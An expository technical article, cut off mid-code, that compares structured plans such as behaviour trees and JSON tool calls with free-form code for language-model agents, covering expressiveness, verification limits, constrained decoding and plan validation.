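# Structured plans versus free-form code in agents controlled by language models

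## How a model's text becomes an agent's action

A language model produces text. Other software has to turn that text into an operation and carry it out to move a game character, a robot arm or a file on a disk. The model and that software together make up an agent, and whoever builds the agent has to decide what form the model's text must take.

A language model can control an agent in two broad ways. It can write a structured plan, using only elements that the format's designers listed in advance. Or it can write free-form code in a general-purpose language such as Python or JavaScript, which an interpreter then runs. The choice affects what the agent can do and how well people can read, limit and alter its behaviour.

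### From text to operation

Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes this process for the company's Claude models. A developer writes a schema for each available operation, giving its name and the inputs it takes. To call an operation, the model replies with the name and a set of arguments in JSON, a plain-text notation for named values. The developer's application extracts the arguments, runs the operation and includes the result in its next request to the model. This loop repeats until the model replies without calling another operation. The model receives the schema and the result, but not the code that runs the operation.

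A model's plan or program ultimately calls primitives, which are ready-made conditions and actions that it can refer to by name. For example, a guard in a shooter game might have two conditions, `enemy_visible` and `low_health`, and three actions, `shoot`, `retreat` and `patrol`. The `retreat` action may run several hundred lines of path-finding code, but the model only has to write its name.

An interpreter executes free-form code line by line, whereas a structured plan goes to a parser that looks up names. In code, the primitives are ordinary functions among many others that the program could call.

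The two routes overlap in practice because a structured message can carry code. Anthropic's documented tools include one for shell commands and one for code execution. A call to either is well-formed JSON, but one of its arguments is a command or a program, so the list of permitted tools no longer shows what the agent can do. Whether an agent counts as using structured plans or free-form code depends on what the software finally executes, even if the call is structured.

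### The range of formats

Several formats fall between one word from a list and an arbitrary program. Here they are for the guard, from most to least restricted.

| Format | What the model writes for the guard | What people fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Choice from a menu | `retreat` | Every possible output |
| JSON tool call | `{"name": "retreat", "arguments": {}}` | Function names and types of argument |
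| Behaviour tree | The five names, arranged under a few kinds of node | The names and the kinds of node |
| Code limited to a given library | A Python function that calls the five names | The functions that reach the game |
| Unrestricted code | Any Python program | Only the language and the machine |

The menu has a clear early example in robotics. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, controlled a mobile robot in a kitchen with a method called SayCan, in which the model never composes a command. For every skill on a fixed list, the software computes the probability that the model assigns to the skill's description as the next step. It multiplies this by a second estimate, from a separately trained function, of the chance that the skill would succeed in the robot's current situation:

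score(skill) = p(description | instruction) × p(success | situation, description)

In SayCan, the robot performs the skill with the highest score, the software adds that skill to the prompt, and the scoring repeats until "done" scores highest. A language model that isn't limited to a list of skills may output a plan to use a vacuum cleaner on a spilled drink, but SayCan can choose vacuuming only if it is on the list.

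The number of options a model is given can affect how accurately it chooses. In *SharedKV-BT* (Wake and Wagle, 2026), a small open model chose skills and objects for a simulated robot that sorts groceries into bins. It chose either from only the options valid at the current stage of the task or from all options at once. On 120 saved situations, it picked the right skill and object 113 times with the shorter list and 90 times with the full list. Many of these situations repeat, so the counts describe this task and are not a general rate.

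In a JSON tool call, the model chooses a function from a list and also supplies its arguments, each of which may be a number, a sentence or, as above, a program. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) describes JSON tool calling as the dominant interface in deployed agents, but its evidence is thin, consisting of production memory systems such as Chronos. It also reports that the infrastructure company Cloudflare now ships code execution, still marked experimental, as the native way for agents on its platform to use tools.

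With a behaviour tree, the model writes a whole arrangement of primitives instead of one call. It usually writes the tree in a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language made for one kind of task. *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes PORTAL, a system for shooter games that uses a DSL with four kinds of node.

Code that calls a given library gives the model more freedom than a structured plan. In *Code as Policies* (2022), roboticists at Google showed a model some commands in everyday language, each paired with Python code, and the model then wrote new Python for new commands. Its programs processed the output of object detectors, called functions that move the robot, and could define functions of their own. Designers may try to limit a program to the library just by telling the model which functions exist, but this doesn't stop the program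 from using others. To enforce the limit, they can run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what running code can reach.

At the free-form end, the model may use whatever the language and the machine offer. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, a system that lets a model import existing Python packages and read the interpreter's error messages. A loop in one program can apply the same series of tools to every item in a list, whereas a JSON agent would need a new action for each item.

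The line between structured plans and free-form code falls between the behaviour tree and the library-limited program, and it is easy to cross without noticing. In *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications*, Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues (2022) distinguish external domain-specific languages (DSLs), which have their own file format, from internal ones, which consist of calls in a host language. In the open-source robot projects they examined, developers using an external DSL were limited to its constructs, while those using an internal one tended to move parts of the control flow out of the behaviour model and into ordinary code. So a language model that builds a tree through a Python library is writing free-form code, even if the result looks like a tree on a diagram.

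### Choosing each action, or writing the policy beforehand

A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. In SayCan, the software consults the model before every step, and the model's answers serve as the policy instead of a written rule. Alternatively, the model can write the policy once, and the game or robot then runs it without the model. Xu and colleagues call the model an "actor" in the first case and an "architect" in the second.

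A model can write either structured output or code, and it can do so step by step or beforehand. SayCan and the JSON loop choose step by step from structured options, while CodeAct writes a piece of Python at each step. PORTAL writes a structured plan beforehand, and a growing group of systems write a program beforehand. For example, *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code develop a policy program, in some settings from recorded play alone, and then tests the program without further model calls.

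Speed is the most obvious reason to write the policy first. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* using GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 browser games that keep running while the agent thinks. Their software could send the game one action every 200 milliseconds. A request to Qwen3.8-27B, the larger of their models, took a median of 1.4 to 4.3 seconds depending on the set-up, long enough to send 7 to 21 actions. The agent can carry out previously queued actions while it waits, but it chose them based on an earlier view of the screen. A program that Qwen3.8-27B had written for the puzzle game 2048 read the board and chose a move in about 5 milliseconds.

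The written programs also scored better, getting 47.80% of the way to the goal on average, against 30.90% for a model that played directly. Much of that gap may have other causes. The direct player was a much smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, and each coding run could submit up to eight programs and counted only the best. When Qiu and colleagues used the 27-billion-parameter model on both sides, for 31 of the tasks, the averages were 32.30% for programs and 26.46% for direct play, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.60 to 13.15 points. No condition had a model write a behaviour tree beforehand, so the experiment provides evidence about when the model should reason but very little about whether behaviour trees work better than code.

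There are halfway arrangements. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, started from a chess competition in which 78% of the losses of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came from illegal moves. They had the same model write code around itself, in one of three ways:

- the code lists legal moves and the model ranks them;
- the model proposes a move and the code checks it, sending the model back with a warning if the move is illegal;
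- the code chooses the move alone.

On 16 single-player text games, the code that played alone earned an average reward of 0.870 and cost almost nothing to run, while GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting earned 0.844. Lou and colleagues did not test this approach on two-player games, where a complete policy is much harder to write because it must account for an opponent's strategy.

People can also write the tree and let the model choose within it. In *BT-Agent* (2026), a model picks one robot skill at a time, and behaviour trees prepared beforehand control whether and how that skill runs. The phrase "an agent with a behaviour tree" may therefore refer to a model that wrote its own tree or to one constrained by an existing tree.

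A policy written beforehand covers only the situations its author thought of, until somebody runs the model again to revise it. A model that chooses each action can at least respond to something new when it appears, if the game allows enough time.

### How a behaviour tree runs

Behaviour trees come from computer games, where programmers had mostly used finite state machines, in which each activity carries its own rules for switching to others. With *n* activities there are up to *n*² possible switches, and a programmer who removes one activity has to revise every switch that led to it. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) finds it unclear who first proposed the tree, since the ideas spread through blog posts and conference talks, but it credits Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern, and Damian Isla, with important steps. *Handling Complexity in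 the Halo 2 AI* (Isla, 2005) describes a structure of about 50 behaviours that had to run at least 30 times a second. Its most common rule was a prioritised list, in which the first behaviour that can run does so and a more important one may interrupt it later. Roboticists adopted behaviour trees later. ROS 2, the current version of a widely used robot software framework, made them the main way to customise its navigation system.

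The inner nodes of a behavior tree set the order in which its leaves, the conditions and actions, are tried. In each execution step, called a tick, a signal travels down from the root, and each node it reaches returns success, failure or running to its parent. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017) give the standard definitions in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, where they call the selector a "fallback".

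| Node | Returns success | Returns failure | Returns running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | When every child succeeds | As soon as a child fails | As soon as a child is running |
| Selector | As soon as a child succeeds | When every child fails | As soon as a child is running |
| Condition | If it is true | If it is false | Never |
| Action | When it is complete | When it cannot be completed | While it is under way |

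Sequence and selector nodes both pass the tick to their children in order, from left to right in a diagram or from top to bottom in text. A sequence stops at the first child that does not succeed, and a selector stops at the first child that does not fail. Most libraries add other nodes, such as one that inverts its child's result. None of the libraries analysed in *Behavior Trees in Action* (Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues, 2020) has a general jump from one part of the tree to another.

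The guard's policy fits in eight lines:

```
selector:
    sequence:
        condition: low_health
        action: retreat
    sequence:
        condition: enemy_visible
        action: shoot
    action: patrol
```

Suppose the guard is healthy and sees an enemy. The tick enters the selector, which passes it to the upper sequence. `low_health` returns failure, so that sequence returns failure without reaching `retreat`. The selector moves on to the lower sequence. `enemy_visible` returns success, the tick reaches `shoot`, and the guard opens fire. The burst takes about a second, so `shoot` returns running, and so does the sequence. The selector then returns running too, without ticking `patrol`.

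The enemy fires back, and the guard's health drops below the threshold while it is still shooting. The next tick starts from the root. This time `low_health` returns success, so the tick reaches `retreat`, which returns running. The selector stops there. Because `shoot` receives no tick, the software halts it, and the guard runs for cover. The order of the branches makes the guard break off its attack, so the designer doesn't need a separate rule for this.

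That result depends on checking the upper branches again at every tick, which not all libraries do by default. *Adaptive Manipulation using Behavior Trees* (2024) uses two versions of each inner node. The plain version goes straight back to the child that was running, and only the "reactive" one checks the earlier children again. With plain nodes, the guard would finish its burst before the tree checked its health. The same eight lines can therefore produce different behavior, so a reader has to know which rule the software follows. The frequency of ticks also matters. According to Game AI Pro's *The Behavior Tree Starter Kit*, many games update each tree on every other frame or five times a second.

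### The same guard in Python

```python
def guard():
    if low_health():
        retreat()
    elif enemy_visible():
        shoot()
    else:
        patrol()
```

If the game calls `guard()` on every tick, and if starting one action cancels the last, this function behaves like the tree in both situations above. The two differ when an action fails. Suppose the guard is badly hurt, an enemy is in view and a locked door blocks the way out. In the tree, `retreat` returns failure, so the upper sequence fails and the selector tries the lower branch, which makes the guard turn and shoot. In the Python version, the call to `retreat()` has no effect and the guard stands still. A programmer can fix this by checking what `retreat()` returns, but has to remember to add the check.

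Python also accepts lines that have no counterpart in the tree. This one could go anywhere in the function:

```python
open("savegame.dat", "w").close()
```

Suppose the model writes a line of code that opens the player's saved game for writing, which empties the file, and then closes it. An interpreter with access to the file will run that line. The tree format cannot express it, because each leaf must be one of five named actions and none of them touches a file. If the model wrote `action: erase_save`, a check against the list would reject the plan before the game started. This protection depends on what the list contains. If a developer added a primitive that runs shell commands, the tree could empty the file too. The freedom of code also lets the model write useful lines, such as a calculation of where a running enemy will be when the bullet arrives.

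### What the choice of format decides

Three practical questions follow from the choice, and the guard is small enough to make each of them look easier than it is.

Anyone can read an eight-line plan in either format. Isla was worried about what happens at 50 behaviours, and warned that designers who can no longer reason about a system lose control of it. Claims that trees are readable are common. *MinionsLLM* (2025) states that inexperienced users can understand them without long explanations, and supports this with a citation. A harder test of readability is whether someone who has read a policy can predict what the agent will do. The two versions of the selector show how a reader could follow every word and still predict wrongly.

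A structured plan can be restricted to a list of permitted actions. In a game, this prevents a guard's plan from accessing the saved game, but a badly ordered behavior tree can still send a dying guard into a fight. The format of free-form code does not restrict its actions, so any limits must be imposed separately.

A behaviour tree can be easier to edit than Python code, but people who do not program may still struggle to change it. To make the guard fight to the death, a level designer can move the three-line `enemy_visible` branch of the tree above the other one. The same move in Python puts an `elif` before any `if`, and the program no longer runs. However, Ghzouli and colleagues found that the behaviour-tree languages they studied in robotics are clearly designed for developers, and that the robot languages meant for end users, often made of visual blocks, still require technical skill.

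## What each format can express and what can be checked before it runs

Each leaf of the guard's behaviour tree can return only success, failure or running, so `enemy_visible` can indicate whether an enemy is there but not its position or speed.

A Python program can use all of that. This function works out where to aim so that the bullet meets a running enemy:

```python
def aim_point(enemy):
    seconds = distance_to(enemy) / BULLET_SPEED
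    return enemy.position + enemy.velocity * seconds
```

The code keeps a number in a variable, does arithmetic on what other functions return, and defines a new function that the rest of the program can call. A plain behaviour tree can do none of this, so a programmer who wants a tree-controlled guard to aim ahead of its target has to put the calculation inside a primitive. Plain behaviour trees also lack unbounded loops, which repeat a step until some condition holds, however long that takes.

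Few real trees are plain, though. Most libraries have decorators, nodes that change how a single child runs, and developers can write their own. Ghzouli and colleagues describe an inspection robot whose tree uses a decorator to repeat an exploration up to ten times. Many libraries also have a shared store, often called a blackboard, that any leaf can read from or write to.

### What memory adds

Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, worked out mathematically how much such additions matter. They compared behaviour trees with three other ways of choosing a robot's next action:

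- a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends at an action;
- a teleo-reactive program, which is a list of rules and applies the first one whose condition is true;
- a finite state machine, which is always in one of several states, each with its own action, and moves between them when certain inputs arrive.

In their framework, a controller is a rule *f* that takes all the inputs so far and returns an action. The input at each tick is a set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether `low_health` returned success. A controller is reactive if only the latest input matters:

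f(x₀, x₁, …, xₙ) = r(xₙ)

An alarm that keeps ringing after a break-in is not reactive, because the same input, a quiet building, produces silence before the break-in and ringing after it.

Decision trees, teleo-reactive programs and plain behaviour trees can express every reactive controller and nothing else. State machines can also express controllers that depend on earlier inputs, such as the alarm, because their current state depends on those inputs. All four formats become equally expressive if the designer adds an auxiliary variable, an extra value that actions can set and conditions can read.

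| Expressive power | Formats |
|---|---|
| Reactive controllers only | Decision trees, teleo-reactive programs and behaviour trees, all without memory |
| Somewhat more | Behaviour trees with memory nodes |
| Everything a state machine can express | State machines, and any of the other three with an auxiliary variable |

Every controller in the table has a fixed number of states or stored values, while almost all practical programming languages can express any algorithm, given enough memory. For example, a guard controlled by a Python program could count everyone who enters and leaves a building and lock the door when the two counts match, however large they get. A controller with a fixed number of states would lose count once the crowd was large enough.

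Even a guard that has to visit three posts in turn needs memory. The obvious tree is a sequence of three actions: `go_to_post_1`, `go_to_post_2` and `go_to_post_3`. When the guard reaches the first post, the first action returns success and the guard sets off for the second. At the next tick, the signal starts from the root again. The guard has left the first post, so `go_to_post_1` returns running and the guard turns back. It never reaches the second post. Between the two posts, the inputs are the same whether or not the guard has already visited the first one, so a tree without memory has to choose the same action in both cases.

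The designer can keep the number of the next post in a shared store:

```
selector:
    sequence:
        condition: next_post_is_1
        action: go_to_post_1
        action: set_next_post_to_2
    sequence:
        condition: next_post_is_2
        action: go_to_post_2
        action: set_next_post_to_3
    sequence:
        condition: next_post_is_3
        action: go_to_post_3
        action: set_next_post_to_1
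```

This works, but it makes the tree harder to read. Biggar and colleagues call a controller readable when its layout on the page closely matches what the robot does. In the guard's original tree, higher branches were more urgent. Here a designer could shuffle the three branches without changing what the guard does, so a reader can no longer tell from their order what comes first. The reader also can't understand a single branch without finding out which other branch sets the number. Biggar and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants this kind of behaviour would often do better to draw the state machine. They argued this from the structure of the diagrams and did not test it on readers.

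Memory nodes are a compromise. A sequence with memory skips children that have already succeeded, so the obvious three-action plan works without a shared store. However, the node's memory resets when it succeeds or fails. If a locked gate makes `go_to_post_2` fail, the guard starts again from the first post, whereas the tree with the shared store tries the second post again. Designers can also hide the memory inside a primitive. A condition called `post_1_done` looks like any other leaf, but its result depends on past events in a way the tree doesn't show.

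In Python the round takes two lines:

```python
for post in (1, 2, 3):
    go_to(post)
```

If `go_to` waits until the guard arrives, the interpreter's place in the loop keeps track of the guard's progress. But the program doesn't check the guard's health during the walk unless someone writes that check into `go_to`. In the tree, the branches above the walk make that check.

### Trees and state machines

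State machines can express more than plain trees and are sometimes easier to read, but their many transitions make them hard to change. In *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024), Iovino, Förster and colleagues measured this difficulty on a robot that fetches a cube. They built a tree and a state machine from the same skills, and the robot behaved much the same under both. They then added new behaviours and counted how many nodes and connections each addition changed.

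| Behaviour added | Changes to the tree | Changes to the state machine |
|---|---|---|
| Tuck in the arm after grasping | 6 | 5 |
| Try a safer movement if the usual one fails | 2 | 4 |
| Dock at the end | 8 | 5 |
| Recharge when the battery is low | 8 | 8 |
| The same recharging, in a task with five cubes | 6 | 26 |

Neither format is clearly better on the small task. In the five-cube task, however, the robot may need to recharge at any moment, so the state machine needs a new transition from nearly every state, while the tree needs one branch placed before the rest. To change which of two urgent behaviours comes first, a designer swaps two branches in the tree but must edit the code of every state in the state machine.

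These are counts of diagram elements in designs drawn by the researchers, who did not time any developers. Iovino and colleagues also think that trees take longer to learn, and that a state machine makes it easier for an operator to see what the robot may do next. They advise against shared-store variables, since two leaves that use the same variable are no longer independent. The guard's round keeps its number in the shared store, so it loses part of the advantage shown in the table.

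Many real projects may also be too small to benefit much. Ghzouli and colleagues examined 75 behaviour trees and 75 state machines from open-source robot projects and found that most of both kinds were shallow and of moderate size. Developers could have reused whole branches of a tree by reference, but with both formats they mostly copied a task and adapted the copy.

Neither study tested whether trees are easier to change than Python. Critics of state machines usually complain that a transition resembles `go to`, an old programming instruction that jumps to another line and carries on from there. A tree works more like a function call, which returns to where it was called. Python has function calls and no `go to`, so a well-organised Python program might be as easy to extend as a tree.

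### Listing every case

Because a plain tree is so limited, someone can list every choice it will ever make. A tree with no memory and five yes-or-no inputs has 2⁵ = 32 cases. The guard's original tree has five such inputs: whether `low_health` is true, whether `enemy_visible` is true, and whether each of its three actions fails. The actions' return values count as inputs because a failed action sends the tick on to the next branch. Whether an action returns success or running doesn't affect the choice in this tree.

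| Situation | Cases | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Low health, retreat does not fail | 8 | `retreat` |
| Low health, retreat fails, enemy visible, shooting does not fail | 2 | `shoot` |
| Low health, retreat fails, and either no enemy is visible or shooting fails | 6 | `patrol` |
| Good health, enemy visible, shooting does not fail | 4 | `shoot` |
| Good health, enemy visible, shooting fails | 4 | `patrol` |
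| Good health, no enemy visible | 8 | `patrol` |

A designer can look up whether a badly hurt guard ever shoots. The guard shoots in two cases, both with its retreat blocked. In six cases it goes back on patrol while badly hurt, which the designer may not have intended. In half of the 18 cases that end at `patrol`, that action also fails, leaving the guard with nothing to do.

Each further input doubles the list of cases. Iovino and colleagues use a rule of thumb for trees of their kind, which gives their 77-node tree about 22 actions and 22 conditions. That makes 44 inputs and about 18 trillion cases, too many for a person to read. Software can still check such a tree by reasoning about many cases at once. A shared store adds combinations, and the checker then has to follow sequences of ticks, but the number of situations remains finite if the stored values come from a fixed set.

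Even a complete list shows only single choices, so it misses faults that appear over time. Iovino and colleagues describe a robot that drives to the delivery station before it has picked up its cube. It starts back for the cube, but because it has left the station, the tree immediately sends it there again. They call this chattering, and without a limit on ticks it never stops. To find it in advance, a checker needs a description of how each action changes the inputs. The list also doesn't show what happens inside a primitive, which is ordinary code and just as uncertain.

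The list also holds only for a particular library, so a tree checked for one library may make the guard behave differently in another. The 32 cases assume reactive nodes. With plain nodes, which go straight back to the running child, the guard's choice also depends on the previous tick, and the list is wrong. Libraries differ in other ways too. Ghzouli and colleagues found no agreement in the literature on whether the children of a parallel node, which runs several branches together, run simultaneously or in turn. They also note that behaviour trees in Unreal Engine 4, a widely used game engine, mainly respond to events, while robot libraries rely on regular ticks.

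### Why there is no general check for programs

The short Python version of the guard is as easy to check as the tree, because it has two conditions and no loops, which gives four cases. But a model allowed to write Python may write any Python program, and no method can determine what every Python program will do.

The basic result is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose someone had written a function `halts` that takes any program and always answers correctly whether it will finish. Then someone else could write this:

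```python
def contrary():
    if halts(contrary):
        while True:
            pass
```

If `halts` returns true for `contrary`, `contrary` loops forever. If it returns false, `contrary` finishes at once. Either answer is wrong, so nobody can write a `halts` that works for every program.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, meaning any question whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. The same difficulty affects questions about an agent's actions. If a program carries out a long calculation and then empties the player's saved-game file, a checker must decide whether the calculation ends to know whether the program ever empties it, and no checker can do that for every calculation.

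Strictly, these results apply to machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, but far too many to check one by one. A checker can also avoid the problem by rejecting every program it can't verify, though it will then reject some harmless ones. The formats therefore differ in what they guarantee, since every plain tree with yes-or-no inputs has a finite list of choices, while free-form code needs a separate argument for each program.

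### Proofs about particular programs

Such an argument can be a formal proof. Somebody writes a specification, which states precisely what the program should do, and then a proof that the program meets it. A proof checker, a much smaller piece of software, checks each step of the proof.

Formal proofs used to take experts years, and language models are now making them much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs built on these libraries. They show that, in a model of the computer and on inputs under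 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the model writing a proof doesn't have to be reliable, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A game or robot could therefore require a proof of some property, such as never opening a file, before accepting a model's program. The halting problem still applies, so when a model fails to find a proof, the program may be unsafe, or the proof may just be hard to find.

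A proof also covers only what the specification states. The blog post *log who watches the watchers* gives an example from a compression program. The theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 gigabyte returns the original. It doesn't cover damaged files.

Specifications can also be nearly empty. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 passes, even when the list is 5, 3, 7. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Verified but Vacuous* and measure how often verified programs have such gaps. They used another team's method to have Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 short programming exercises ten times each in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% contained no statement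 about what the result should be, and only 1.9% tied their proof to a definition in the specification.

This was partly due to the prompt, whose worked example contained no such statements. The 1.9% also excludes some useful statements that didn't refer to a separate definition. In a second system, Vempaty and colleagues required every proof to refer to such a definition, but 11.48% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of Rust exercises, and 14.82% did on another. A passed proof is therefore much better evidence that a program is correct when someone has also checked the specification.

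As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in writing specifications. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that this is already the bottleneck, though they write for a company that sells verification. More basically, Wayne (2026) points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* that a property must be stated before it can be verified. "The program never crashes" is easy to state for almost any software. A game designer can also state that a badly hurt guard must retreat whenever it can, then check this rule against the 32 cases or ask a model to prove that a Python program follows it, but it is much harder to write a specification for a guard that is fun to fight.

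## Limiting the actions in a structured plan

Developers can enforce a rule as simple as "the guard may use only these five names" without a formal proof. With a structured plan, they can choose which primitives exist, block forbidden tokens while the model is writing, and reject a finished plan before it runs.

### The list of primitives

The guard's tree can use only the listed primitives, so it cannot access the saved game, even if somebody has tricked the model into trying to erase the save.

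An action's arguments need limits too. A `go_to` action that accepts any pair of coordinates can send a robot anywhere on its map. Restricting the argument to six named rooms limits the action to six destinations.

The list of permitted actions can also change as a task goes on. Wake and Wagle had a model direct a robot to stack blocks in a simulator. When the software offered only the actions that suited the current stage, and checked each result before moving on, the robot completed all ten runs. When the software offered every action, without that check, the robot failed all ten runs and the model chose 60 actions out of order. In a separate replay, Wake and Wagle kept the model's scores fixed and removed only the stage limits. In 10 of 15 saved situations, the highest-scoring action on the full permitted list was then to declare the task finished, although the robot had not yet grasped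 or placed the block.

### Masking tokens while the model writes

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one of them. Constrained decoding changes this draw. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe it as a loop:

1. A program called a grammar engine reads the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. This set is the mask.
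2. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every token outside the mask to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. It draws a token, adds it to the text and starts again, until it draws the token that marks the end.

Let p(t) be the model's probability for token t, and let m(t) be 1 if the grammar allows t and 0 if it doesn't. The software then draws t with probability

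q(t) = p(t) m(t) / Σᵤ p(u) m(u)

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

Suppose the model is writing the guard's tree and has just written `action:`. The grammar allows only `shoot`, `retreat` and `patrol` next, so those three tokens share all the probability.

| Token | p(t) | m(t) | p(t) m(t) | q(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `re` | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| `shoot` | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
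| `erase` | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mask allows `re` because it can still become `retreat`. No permitted action begins with `erase`, so the model cannot write `erase_save`. The two remaining products add up to 0.8, and dividing each by 0.8 gives the last column.

Finding the mask is harder than it looks in the table. A grammar is written in terms of whole names and brackets, but a token may contain half a name, or the end of one name and the symbol after it. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls this mismatch the main source of complexity in building an engine. The engine also has to find the mask again at every step, for a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens.

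### How a mask can change the plan

The mask checks only whether a token can lead to a valid output, not how likely the model is to produce one after that token. Suppose after `re` the model would write `load` with probability 0.98 and `treat` with probability 0.02. There is no `reload` action, so the mask removes `load` and the model has to write `treat`. The guard now retreats in 62.5% of the plans.

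Without the mask, the model would write `retreat` with probability 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 and `shoot` with probability 0.3. If a developer let it write freely and discarded every invalid plan, about 3% of the remaining plans (0.01 / 0.31) would contain `retreat`. The mask raises that share by turning most of the attempts to reload into retreats.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, defined the distribution that a constrained model should follow. If P(w) is the model's probability for a whole output w, each valid output should have the probability

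Q(w) = P(w) / Σ P(w′), summed over all valid outputs w′

and each invalid output should have none. To draw from Q one token at a time, the software would have to replace m(t) with c(t), the probability that the model would go on to complete a valid output after t without any mask. In the example, c is 0.02 for `re` and 1 for `shoot`. Masking in effect rounds every c above zero up to 1.

Park and colleagues showed the effect in a real model, Mixtral. They asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without constraints. They then applied a grammar that allows any five-digit string starting with 1, but only 00000 among those starting with 0. Under the mask, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time and could then only produce 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out the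 same case for a model that assigns all strings equal probability. The grammar allows 17 strings, so 00000 should appear one time in 17, but with masking it appears half the time.

Nobody can compute c exactly in practice, because it covers every possible continuation. Park and colleagues estimate it with ASAp, a method that draws many outputs and lowers its estimate for a token whenever it finds that the token mostly leads to invalid text. The estimates converge on the right values, but according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), they can take thousands of samples to start converging. Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small separate model to predict c from information that the grammar engine already keeps. By a standard measure, the outputs were on average four to five times closer to the correct distribution than with plain masking, and generation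 took at most 1.25 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask unchanged and trains the language model with the mask applied, rewarding complete outputs.

The distortion can affect behaviour trees too. In *ORDER*, Sathi and Tiwari (2026) had small models write trees for a robot arm in the XML format of BehaviorTree.CPP, a widely used library. Enforcing the full grammar at every step made the trees worse. They got working trees by letting the model first reason briefly about the order of the objects, after which the software could set only the opening of the XML.

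A developer can also reduce the mask's effect by listing the permitted names in the prompt. If the model then rarely starts to write a forbidden name, c is close to 1 for every likely token and the mask changes little.

A mask also forces the model to choose something when nothing on the list fits. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) restricted models to a list of tool names. On one benchmark, this removed formatting errors and raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of correct choices from 49.5% to 78.1%. On another benchmark's reliability test, the smaller Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the list led the model to name a tool when none was suitable. Adding a "none of these" option may not be enough. When Wake and Wagle tried one, their model rejected 28 of 30 cases in which no option was valid, but picked the right option in only 17 of the 30 cases that had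 one.

### Speed and coverage of the engines

Geng and colleagues tested six engines on about 10,000 real JSON schemas. The table gives their results for schemas that describe function calls and for large GitHub schemas, which have 100 to 500 fields each. A schema counts as handled if the engine accepted it and the output followed it.

| Engine (January 2025) | Time per token, function calls | Function-call schemas handled | Large schemas handled |
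|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 ms | 90% | 13% |
| Guidance | 6.4 ms | 96% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 30.0 ms | 95% | 39% |
| Outlines | 30.3 ms | 95% | 3% |
| XGrammar | Not tested on the same software | 93% | 28% |
| OpenAI | Not tested | 89% | 9% |
| Gemini | Not tested | 86% | Under 1% |

Guidance was faster than generating without constraints. When the grammar leaves only one possible continuation, as it often does for the brackets and field names in JSON, Guidance inserts the text without running the model. The OpenAI and Gemini rows come from those companies' own models, while the others come from a small Llama model, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. The OpenAI row is also out of date. According to Guidance, whose developers also make the engine LLGuidance, OpenAI had switched to LLGuidance by May 2025, which improved its speed and coverage.

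An agent's tool list is closer to the function-call schemas than to the large ones, so coverage is less of a problem for agents than the last column suggests. However, each request may offer a different set of tools, and the engine has to prepare a new grammar each time. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cuts this preparation from over 1,000 milliseconds with the original XGrammar to about 10. In the paper's test of function calling, the new engine came within 6% of the speed of unconstrained output.

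*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) predicted that constraining output to JSON would slow vLLM, a popular program for running language models, by a factor of at least two. In its test of a recent version, the slowdown was a factor of 1.05 to 1.27. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to leave a structured plan unconstrained.

Some engines still block outputs that a schema allows, and some let through outputs that it forbids. Geng and colleagues tested for both errors with the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 groups of features. XGrammar let through at least one forbidden output in 38 groups, and Guidance did so in one.

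Letting through a forbidden output is the more dangerous error for an agent. Suppose a schema limits a robot's speed to 2 metres per second, but the engine ignores the limit. The developer believes the limit is in force, but the model can still write 20. A second program that checks the finished output would catch this.

### Checking the finished plan

Validation can be simple. This function checks the guard's tree, once a parser has turned the text into nodes:

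```python
LEAVES = {
    "condition": {"low_health", "enemy_visible"},
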